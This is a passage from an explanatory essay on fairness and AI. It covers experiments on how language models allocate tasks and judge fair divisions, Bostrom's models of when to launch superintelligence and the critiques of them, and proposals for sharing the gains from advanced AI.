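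Shi and colleagues treated each task as a job opportunity, so a recipient's welfare was the number of tasks it received. They measured efficiency as successes divided by cost, and equality as 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the task counts, so equality was 1 when every recipient got the same number of tasks. A model's score was efficiency multiplied by equality. They also tested some simple rules that need no language model.

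| Allocator | Equality | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best score of the 20) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Kimi-K2 (most equal) | 0.637 | 47.61 | 28.48 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS (most efficient) | 0.446 | 69.46 | 28.06 |
| GPT-5-High (worst score) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Rule: choose whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
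| Rule: choose among those with the highest returns | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models lean strongly towards utilitarianism and accept severe inequality for the sake of productivity. All 20 models produced more inequality than random choice, but a competent utilitarian would have done much better. Even the most efficient model was little more than half as efficient as the simple rule that aims only at efficiency. GPT-5-High allocated tasks far less equally than the rule that favours whoever has had the fewest, and was only about 14% more efficient. Both single-goal rules also scored higher than every model, and random choice scored higher than 15 of them. It therefore seems at least as likely that the models were poor at the task as that they had a settled preference for a higher total.

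The models' behaviour was also easy to change. Limiting the length of their answers made the allocations more unequal, while threats or temptations in the prompt made the allocations more equal but less efficient. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and no real person gained or lost anything, so the experiment is weak evidence about how current models would treat people.

A newer test found almost the opposite tendency. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) had 11 models choose between four principles of medical ethics in dilemmas about rare diseases, and every model chose justice most often. The choices that appealed to justice most often meant distributing resources equally, and less often giving priority to those in greater need. A model may favour equality in a dilemma about patients and still concentrate work on a few recipients over a hundred rounds, so asking a model about its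 principles is not a reliable way to predict how it will allocate.

Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, compared language models with people. They used an earlier study in which 150 participants each judged ten divisions of treasure among four pirates, and gave each model the same questions in the same order, for 1,500 answers per model. In one question, the whole treasure is worth $236 to the participant and their own share is worth $73. That is more than a quarter of the total, so the share is "proportional", but the participant might still prefer another pirate's share. Some participants said whether their share was acceptable, and others said whether they would swap it for someone else's.

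The seven models in the main comparison agreed with the matching participant on 55% to 67% of the questions. Newer and larger models were not reliably closer to people. GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent, agreed 61% of the time, while the much smaller Phi-4 agreed most often. The models agreed with participants most often when the share was very large or very small, which is also when people agreed most with one another.

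The models were stricter than people about what counts as fair. They strongly favoured envy-free divisions and were much less willing to accept weaker standards, such as one that allows envy if removing a single item from the other person's share would eliminate it. People rated several of the weaker standards as about equally fair. The models also almost never accepted a swap that would make another pirate better off and themselves worse off, whereas some people did.

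The wording of the question also mattered. In their written reasoning, three of the models focused on their own payoff when asked about swapping, but compared their share with a fair standard when asked about acceptability. Since the models were judging their own shares, the results don't show how they would divide treasure among other people. The questions also didn't involve lotteries, so we can't infer whether a model that requires envy-free results would accept equal chances.

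Han and colleagues tried to make two models answer more like people by training them on the participants' answers. The models mostly learned to give the most common answer to each question, so their scores improved but they didn't reproduce the range of opinion. A designer who wants a system to reflect disagreement about fairness will need more data than this and will still have to choose how to combine the different views.

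## How do the rival rules judge the development of superintelligence?

The development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, could resemble the shared-fate version of the ten-person case, in which everyone wins or loses together. If development goes well, superintelligence might cure nearly every disease and stop ageing, but if people lose control of it, it might kill everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has long warned of such catastrophes. Yet Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, finds that people alive today should often want to take the gamble fairly soon, even at a high risk.

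He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette, because people who refuse to play roulette are safe, whereas about 170,000 people already die every day. He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during surgery but will soon die without it.

### A limit of 97%

Bostrom's simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, he assumes that the average person has 40 years left. With it, everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

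(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

so x must be below about 97%. The limit depends on how much longer people would live. If they gained only 20 years, for a total of 60, it would be 33%, or 67% if each year were also twice as good.

Bostrom's model counts only people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work. He also sets aside "arcane" questions, such as the moral status of digital minds. The model treats death as the worst result. If failure instead meant living 1,400 years that were as bad as the years after success would be good, the limit would be 49%. Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

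Most forecasts of the risk are far below 97%. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%. It uses 15% for a wider class of catastrophes, including a permanent loss of human control, and notes that such estimates are very uncertain. At a risk of 5%, launching now would give existing people an expected 1,330 years of life, which is much better for them than never launching. The harder questions are whether it would be better to wait, who would receive the extra years, and whether anyone else's interests should count.

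### Launch now, or wait?

Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people die in the meantime. In Bostrom's next model, people die at a rate of m₀ = 1/40 a year before a launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r. The best time to launch is then

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or immediately if this is negative. Each year of waiting costs about one person in forty their chance of a much longer life. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only while a year of safety work raises the chance of success by about a fortieth of its current level, for example from 80% to 82%. The formula gives these waiting times:

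| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | launch now | 0.7 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

Very fast safety work soon leaves little risk to remove, while very slow work achieves too little to justify waiting unless the risk is extreme. If the risk is 5% today, launching now is better under the formula unless safety work would cut that risk by more than about 37% a year.

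The best time for existing people can still carry a high risk. If the risk is 50% today and falls by 5% a year, they do best to wait about nine years. The risk is then still 32%, and their life expectancy is about 774 years. Waiting about 22 years instead would reduce that life expectancy by a tenth and halve the risk to 16%. Even a modest concern for people outside the model could therefore change the advice a lot.

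Discounting the future also makes people more cautious. At 3% a year, 1,400 expected years count as about 33 and 40 years as about 18, so the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97% to 44%. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, discounting raises the best time to wait before launching from 9.4 to 11.3 years. But if life after a launch were also twice as good, the best wait would drop to 6.7 years.

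Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have a system that is ready to launch, because they can then study that system directly. In his fuller models, the best course is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years, using safety tests to decide when to go ahead. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A medical breakthrough that greatly extended life without superintelligence would justify a longer wait, since fewer people would die in the meantime. He also warns that attempts to pause could backfire, for example by moving the work to less careful developers or by turning a temporary ban into a permanent one.

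### Would it be as good to kill 97% of people?

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his model could also be the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. Critics have used this remark against him. Suppose a launch was certain to kill 97% of people and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. The average would be 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, the same as for a 3% chance that everyone lives that long. This is slightly more than the 40 years expected without a launch, so both launches are improvements by the standard of life expectancy.

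Most people would find the first launch monstrous. The critics argue that the second is worse because it would probably end humanity, while the survivors of the first could have descendants. Anyone who refuses to sacrifice the 97% and cares even a little about future generations should then refuse the shared gamble too.

The rival rules disagree about this comparison. In the table, φ is the square root of the years a person has left, and each figure is the number of years for everyone that would be equally good.

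| | 3% chance that all live | Random 97% die | Known 97% die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-total rule | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| Ex ante egalitarianism | 42 | 42 | 1.3 |
| Expected prioritarianism | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Expected EDE rule | 42 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Without a launch, every rule gives a value of 40. A planner who follows the expected EDE rule can therefore refuse to sacrifice the 97% and still accept the shared gamble, which leaves everyone equally well off.

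Bostrom similarly replied to the critics that choosing the victims at random would equalise people's chances but leave their outcomes radically unequal, which some egalitarians object to. He added that actively killing people may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same, and that the simple model was not meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. He gives reasons why someone might treat the two launches differently, but he doesn't answer the critics' point about descendants, because fairness among living people doesn't help those who will never exist.

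Comparing one person's complaint with another's gives little protection to the 97%. Each victim would lose 40 years if the launch went ahead, while each survivor would miss out on 1,360 years if it did not. By size alone, the survivors have the stronger complaint, however many people die. A contractualist who wants to forbid the killing must either count a harm at least 34 times as heavily as a missed benefit or rule out deliberately harming known people, as Frick's decomposition test does.

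### How cautious should a planner be with a shared risk?

Few people would accept a 97% chance of dying now in return for two more expected years. One possible explanation is that the 1,000th year of a life is worth less to the person living it than the 50th. Bostrom allows for this with a curve, based on health research, in which the value of a life is proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74. Applied to 40 and 1,400 years, without discounting, the curve lowers the highest acceptable risk of death from 97% to about 93%. The curve describes what is good for each person, so even a planner who only maximises expected wellbeing should use it.

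Expected prioritarians have a further reason for caution, because they give extra weight to whoever ends up badly off. If years measure wellbeing and φ is the square root, they accept a launch when

(1 − x) × √1,400 > √40,

which means a risk below about 83%. Under the expected EDE rule the limit stays at 97% for any φ, because everyone shares the same fate.

The 83% also depends on where we put zero. It counts only the years people have left, so immediate death scores zero. We could count whole lives instead. Suppose everyone is 33 now, and would die at 73 without superintelligence and at 1,433 with it. The highest risk that an expected prioritarian should accept is then:

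| ε | Counting years left | Counting whole lives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 91% |
| 1 | none | 79% |
| 2 | none | 44% |

If we count only the years left, a planner with an ε of 1 or more can't accept any risk of immediate death, whatever the reward. That would rule out almost everything people do, so counting whole lives makes more sense at those values. The limits in the second column are all still well above the forecasts of 5% and 15%.

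### Equal risks and catastrophes

Many people think that a disaster that kills everyone is worse than the same expected number of deaths spread over separate accidents. Keeney showed that when risks are independent, as in the example of the three buildings, this view conflicts with a wish to share risks equally. If person i dies with probability pᵢ, the variance of the number of deaths is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). For a given expected number of deaths, this sum is largest when everyone has the same pᵢ.

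Suppose we expect one death among ten people. If one particular person is certain to die and the others are safe, exactly one person dies. If all ten instead face an independent 10% risk, there is a 35% chance that nobody dies but a 7% chance that three or more do. Someone who mainly wants to prevent large disasters should therefore put the whole risk on one person.

The risks from superintelligence are not independent, and this changes the choice. A random draw that kills exactly 97% of people gives everyone the same chance and makes extinction impossible, but its results are extremely unequal. If each person is either killed or spared, the results are equal only when everyone lives or everyone dies, so any risk of death is also a risk of extinction. A gamble in which everyone shares the same fate is therefore the best arrangement for equality, but the worst for avoiding catastrophe.

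Within Bostrom's model there is little reason to mind this, because it leaves out both future generations and the survival of human culture.

### Future generations and consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström attacks this restriction. He points out that Bostrom's earlier work helped found longtermism. Häggström does not think the caveats are enough and worries that policymakers will take the calculations as advice.

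The restriction greatly affects the numbers. Suppose that for every person alive today, a hundred more will live later, for 73 years each, unless a launch kills everyone. Suppose also that superintelligence would do nothing for these later people. Per person alive today, a successful launch then gives 1,400 + 7,300 = 8,700 years of life, and never launching gives 40 + 7,300 = 7,340. If we add up everyone's years, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to about 16%. If superintelligence would let the later generations live for 1,400 years each too, giving it up forever would again mean losing a great many years of life. But those generations would lose little if we launched a few decades later, and everything if an early launch went wrong, so counting them would strengthen the case for waiting.

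These sums count it as a loss if a future person never exists, which is controversial. The rival rules assume a fixed population, so they can't settle whether it is bad that someone never exists.

Häggström's other main objection is that nobody has asked people what they want. He thinks most would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom considers people's concern for others but suggests that it roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and the young may want an earlier one for their parents. Häggström answers that this covers only people alive now, whereas he and many others also care about future generations.

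The best argument for the shared-fate plan is that everyone prefers it. If Häggström is right about people's preferences, that argument doesn't apply here. A planner who goes ahead against most people's wishes because life expectancy would rise is imposing a view about how much long lives are worth. Häggström would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, since requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban. Even then, a large minority would be exposed to a risk they had refused and could not escape.

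### Should we hurry for the sake of the worst off?

Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off is a reason to launch superintelligence earlier. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose if a launch goes wrong, and the old and the sick may not live long enough to benefit from a later, safer launch.

His formula shows how far people's interests differ. Suppose the risk is 50% today and falls by 10% a year. People who have 10 years left on average do best if the launch comes in about four months, while those with 60 years left do best if it comes in nearly 13 years. The formula understates this gap because it assumes a constant death rate. Few 20-year-olds will die in the next two decades, so they could wait much longer with little risk of dying before the launch.

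The argument depends on who counts as worse off. The old have priority if it is whoever has the fewest years left, and the young if it is whoever has lived the fewest years so far. Bostrom rejects the second view with an example of two people, aged 10 and 20, who will both die at 30 without a therapy that would let them live to 50. There is only one dose, and he doubts that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it. He prefers to compare the total length of people's lives. In rich countries, that comparison would probably also favour an earlier launch.

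Bostrom also considers the view that about seventy years make a full life and further years add little. This would favour a much later launch, because the young would have the most to lose and the old would have little to gain. He thinks the view is attractive mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. Many old people value more time highly even today. In a study he cites of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

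But he sets people's priority by how they would fare without superintelligence. An expected prioritarian is concerned with how people end up, and a young person killed by a launch ends up with one of the shortest lives of all. Compare a woman of 75 who has 10 years left with a man of 20 who has 60 left, and apply φ to their whole lives:

| What is lost | Loss with ε = 1 | Loss with ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|
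| He dies at 20 instead of 80 | 1.39 | 0.0375 |
| She dies at 85 instead of 1,475 | 2.85 | 0.0111 |

With an ε of 1, her missed centuries matter about twice as much as his early death, but with an ε of 2, his death matters more than three times as much as her missed centuries. If half the population were like her and half like him, an expected prioritarian with an ε of 2 should launch now rather than never only if the risk were below about 37%. The limit would be 96% under the expected EDE rule with the same ε. So mild priority for the worse off may be a reason to hurry, while strong priority for those who end up worst off can be a reason for caution.

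### What if only some people live longer?

The argument about poverty also depends on the poor receiving the benefits. Bostrom observes that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average, even though their populations are younger, and infers that they would gain more from an early launch. But in his models, everyone who survives gets the longer life.

Suppose instead that a successful launch would give 1,400 years to one known person in ten and leave the others with 40. At a risk of 5%, the one expects 1,330 years and each of the other nine expects 38. This is the named-winner plan on a larger scale, and the nine have a reason to oppose the launch at any risk above zero. The highest acceptable risk is now very different:

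| Who would live 1,400 years | Expected-total rule | Expected EDE rule, ε = 0.5 | Expected EDE rule, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| One person in ten | 77% | 55% | 10% |

Ex ante egalitarianism gives the same figures as the expected EDE rule here. A planner with an ε of 2 would still accept a 5% risk but refuse a 15% risk. Who benefits can therefore matter more than whether the planner judges people's chances or their actual results.

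Sharing a fairly small part of the gain would remove the nine people's objection. If the risk is 15%, each of them needs to live 40 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 47 years after a successful launch to be as well off in expectation as without a launch. Giving each of them about seven more years, or something equally valuable, would take about 64 years in total, while the winner would gain 1,360.

### Is everyone entitled to a share?

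Even if superintelligence posed no risk of extinction, a few people might receive nearly all of the gains. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from transformative technologies such as advanced AI. They say an opportunity to benefit isn't enough, so a fair lottery that left most people with nothing would not meet their standard.

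They offer five arguments:

- **Human rights.** People have a right to essentials such as health care and education, which increasingly depend on technology. This argument is strong while people lack these things but gives them no further claim once they have them.
- **Beneficence.** Developers who can do enormous good at little cost to themselves should do it. Critics may reply that advanced AI is very expensive to build. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that the cost is small compared with the possible gains.
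- **Luck of birth.** A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before the age of five as one born in a high-income country. Not everyone accepts that such unfairness creates a duty to correct it when nobody has done anything wrong.
- **Shared knowledge.** AI developers build on centuries of research and on the work of people all over the world. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that we needn't pay for benefits that we receive passively, but AI companies actively use what others have made to earn money.
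- **The global economy.** People cannot opt out of the rules of world trade and finance, which leave many of them poor. Those who profit from these rules share a responsibility to put this right.

The argument from shared knowledge is the hardest to extend to everyone, since a farmer on a remote island may have contributed nothing to AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that nobody can trace each person's contribution, so the practical solution is to share the gains widely.

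All five arguments count against leaving most of the world with nothing, but they differ in how much sharing they support. The first supports a minimum, while the third could support something close to equality. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that inventors may deserve more than others and reject only the claim that inventors should get all the benefit. In the ten-person case, their view rules out a plan that leaves nine people at 8, but it doesn't settle whether those nine should end up slightly above 10 or at 27.2.

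They also mention, but don't develop, the idea that people may deserve compensation for the risks a technology imposes on them. For superintelligence, this may be the most direct argument. It applies to everyone a launch might kill, including those who contributed nothing to it. The required compensation rises with the risk, from about two extra years of life each at a 5% risk to seven at 15%.

### Would abundance make sharing easy?

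If advanced AI makes the world vastly richer, people may have less reason to fight over shares. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade and eventually provide thousands of AI and robot assistants per person. A country might then do better by accepting a small share of a safely managed boom than by racing for a larger one and risking disaster.

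The arithmetic supports part of this. Suppose ten people have 10 units each, and growth raises the total from 100 to 10,000. If one person takes 95% of the new total and the other nine split the rest equally, they have about 56 each. Even a planner who cared only about the worst off would prefer this outcome to the present.

But the division still matters. With an ε of 2, this outcome is only as good as one in which everyone has about 62 units, although an equal division would give everyone 1,000. If the richest person gave up 1% of their share, each of the others would gain about 19%. A planner who cares about equality therefore has more reason to ask for transfers in a rich world, where a small sacrifice can do a lot of good.

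Whether the transfers happen depends on who has the power to make or refuse them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that a few people could capture the gains. The first country or company to exploit resources in space could come to dominate all others without making anyone poorer in absolute terms. If AI systems did most of the work of economies and governments, those in charge might no longer need other people's labour or support.

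This is the problem of the winner who refuses to pay after the draw, but here nobody may be able to force the winner to pay. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore argues that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before the boom begins. It recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, keeping access to the best AI open to many parties, and agreeing early on rules for resources in space. These measures would help keep anyone from becoming powerful enough to ignore a promise to share wealth, though they do not transfer any wealth themselves.

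### Proposals for sharing the gains

Consumer AI has so far spread quickly through ordinary markets. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh report high rates of use around the world, but doubt that markets alone will ensure everyone benefits. About two billion people still have no internet access, and the infrastructure needed to run advanced AI is unevenly distributed. Wide use is also weak evidence that the benefits are widely shared, because a person can use a cheap AI service while most of the income from it goes elsewhere.

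They describe several proposals for sharing the gains more widely:

- A "Windfall Trust" would hold a percentage of the returns from advanced AI on behalf of all living people.
- António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, has called for a global fund for AI.
- International partnerships would give more countries access to computing power and skilled people.
- Other programmes would help people adapt open AI models to local needs.

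The trust comes closest to the enforceable promise that made the ten-person plan acceptable, provided companies commit before anyone knows which will succeed. The partnerships and open models would mainly give people more opportunities, which is less than the material benefit that Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think everyone is owed. But the partnerships and open models would leave more people with some power of their own if the payments stopped.

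None of these schemes could pay anyone after a launch that killed everybody. They could compensate people for that risk only through what they receive if the launch succeeds, and people who died of other causes before the payments began would have borne the risk without compensation.
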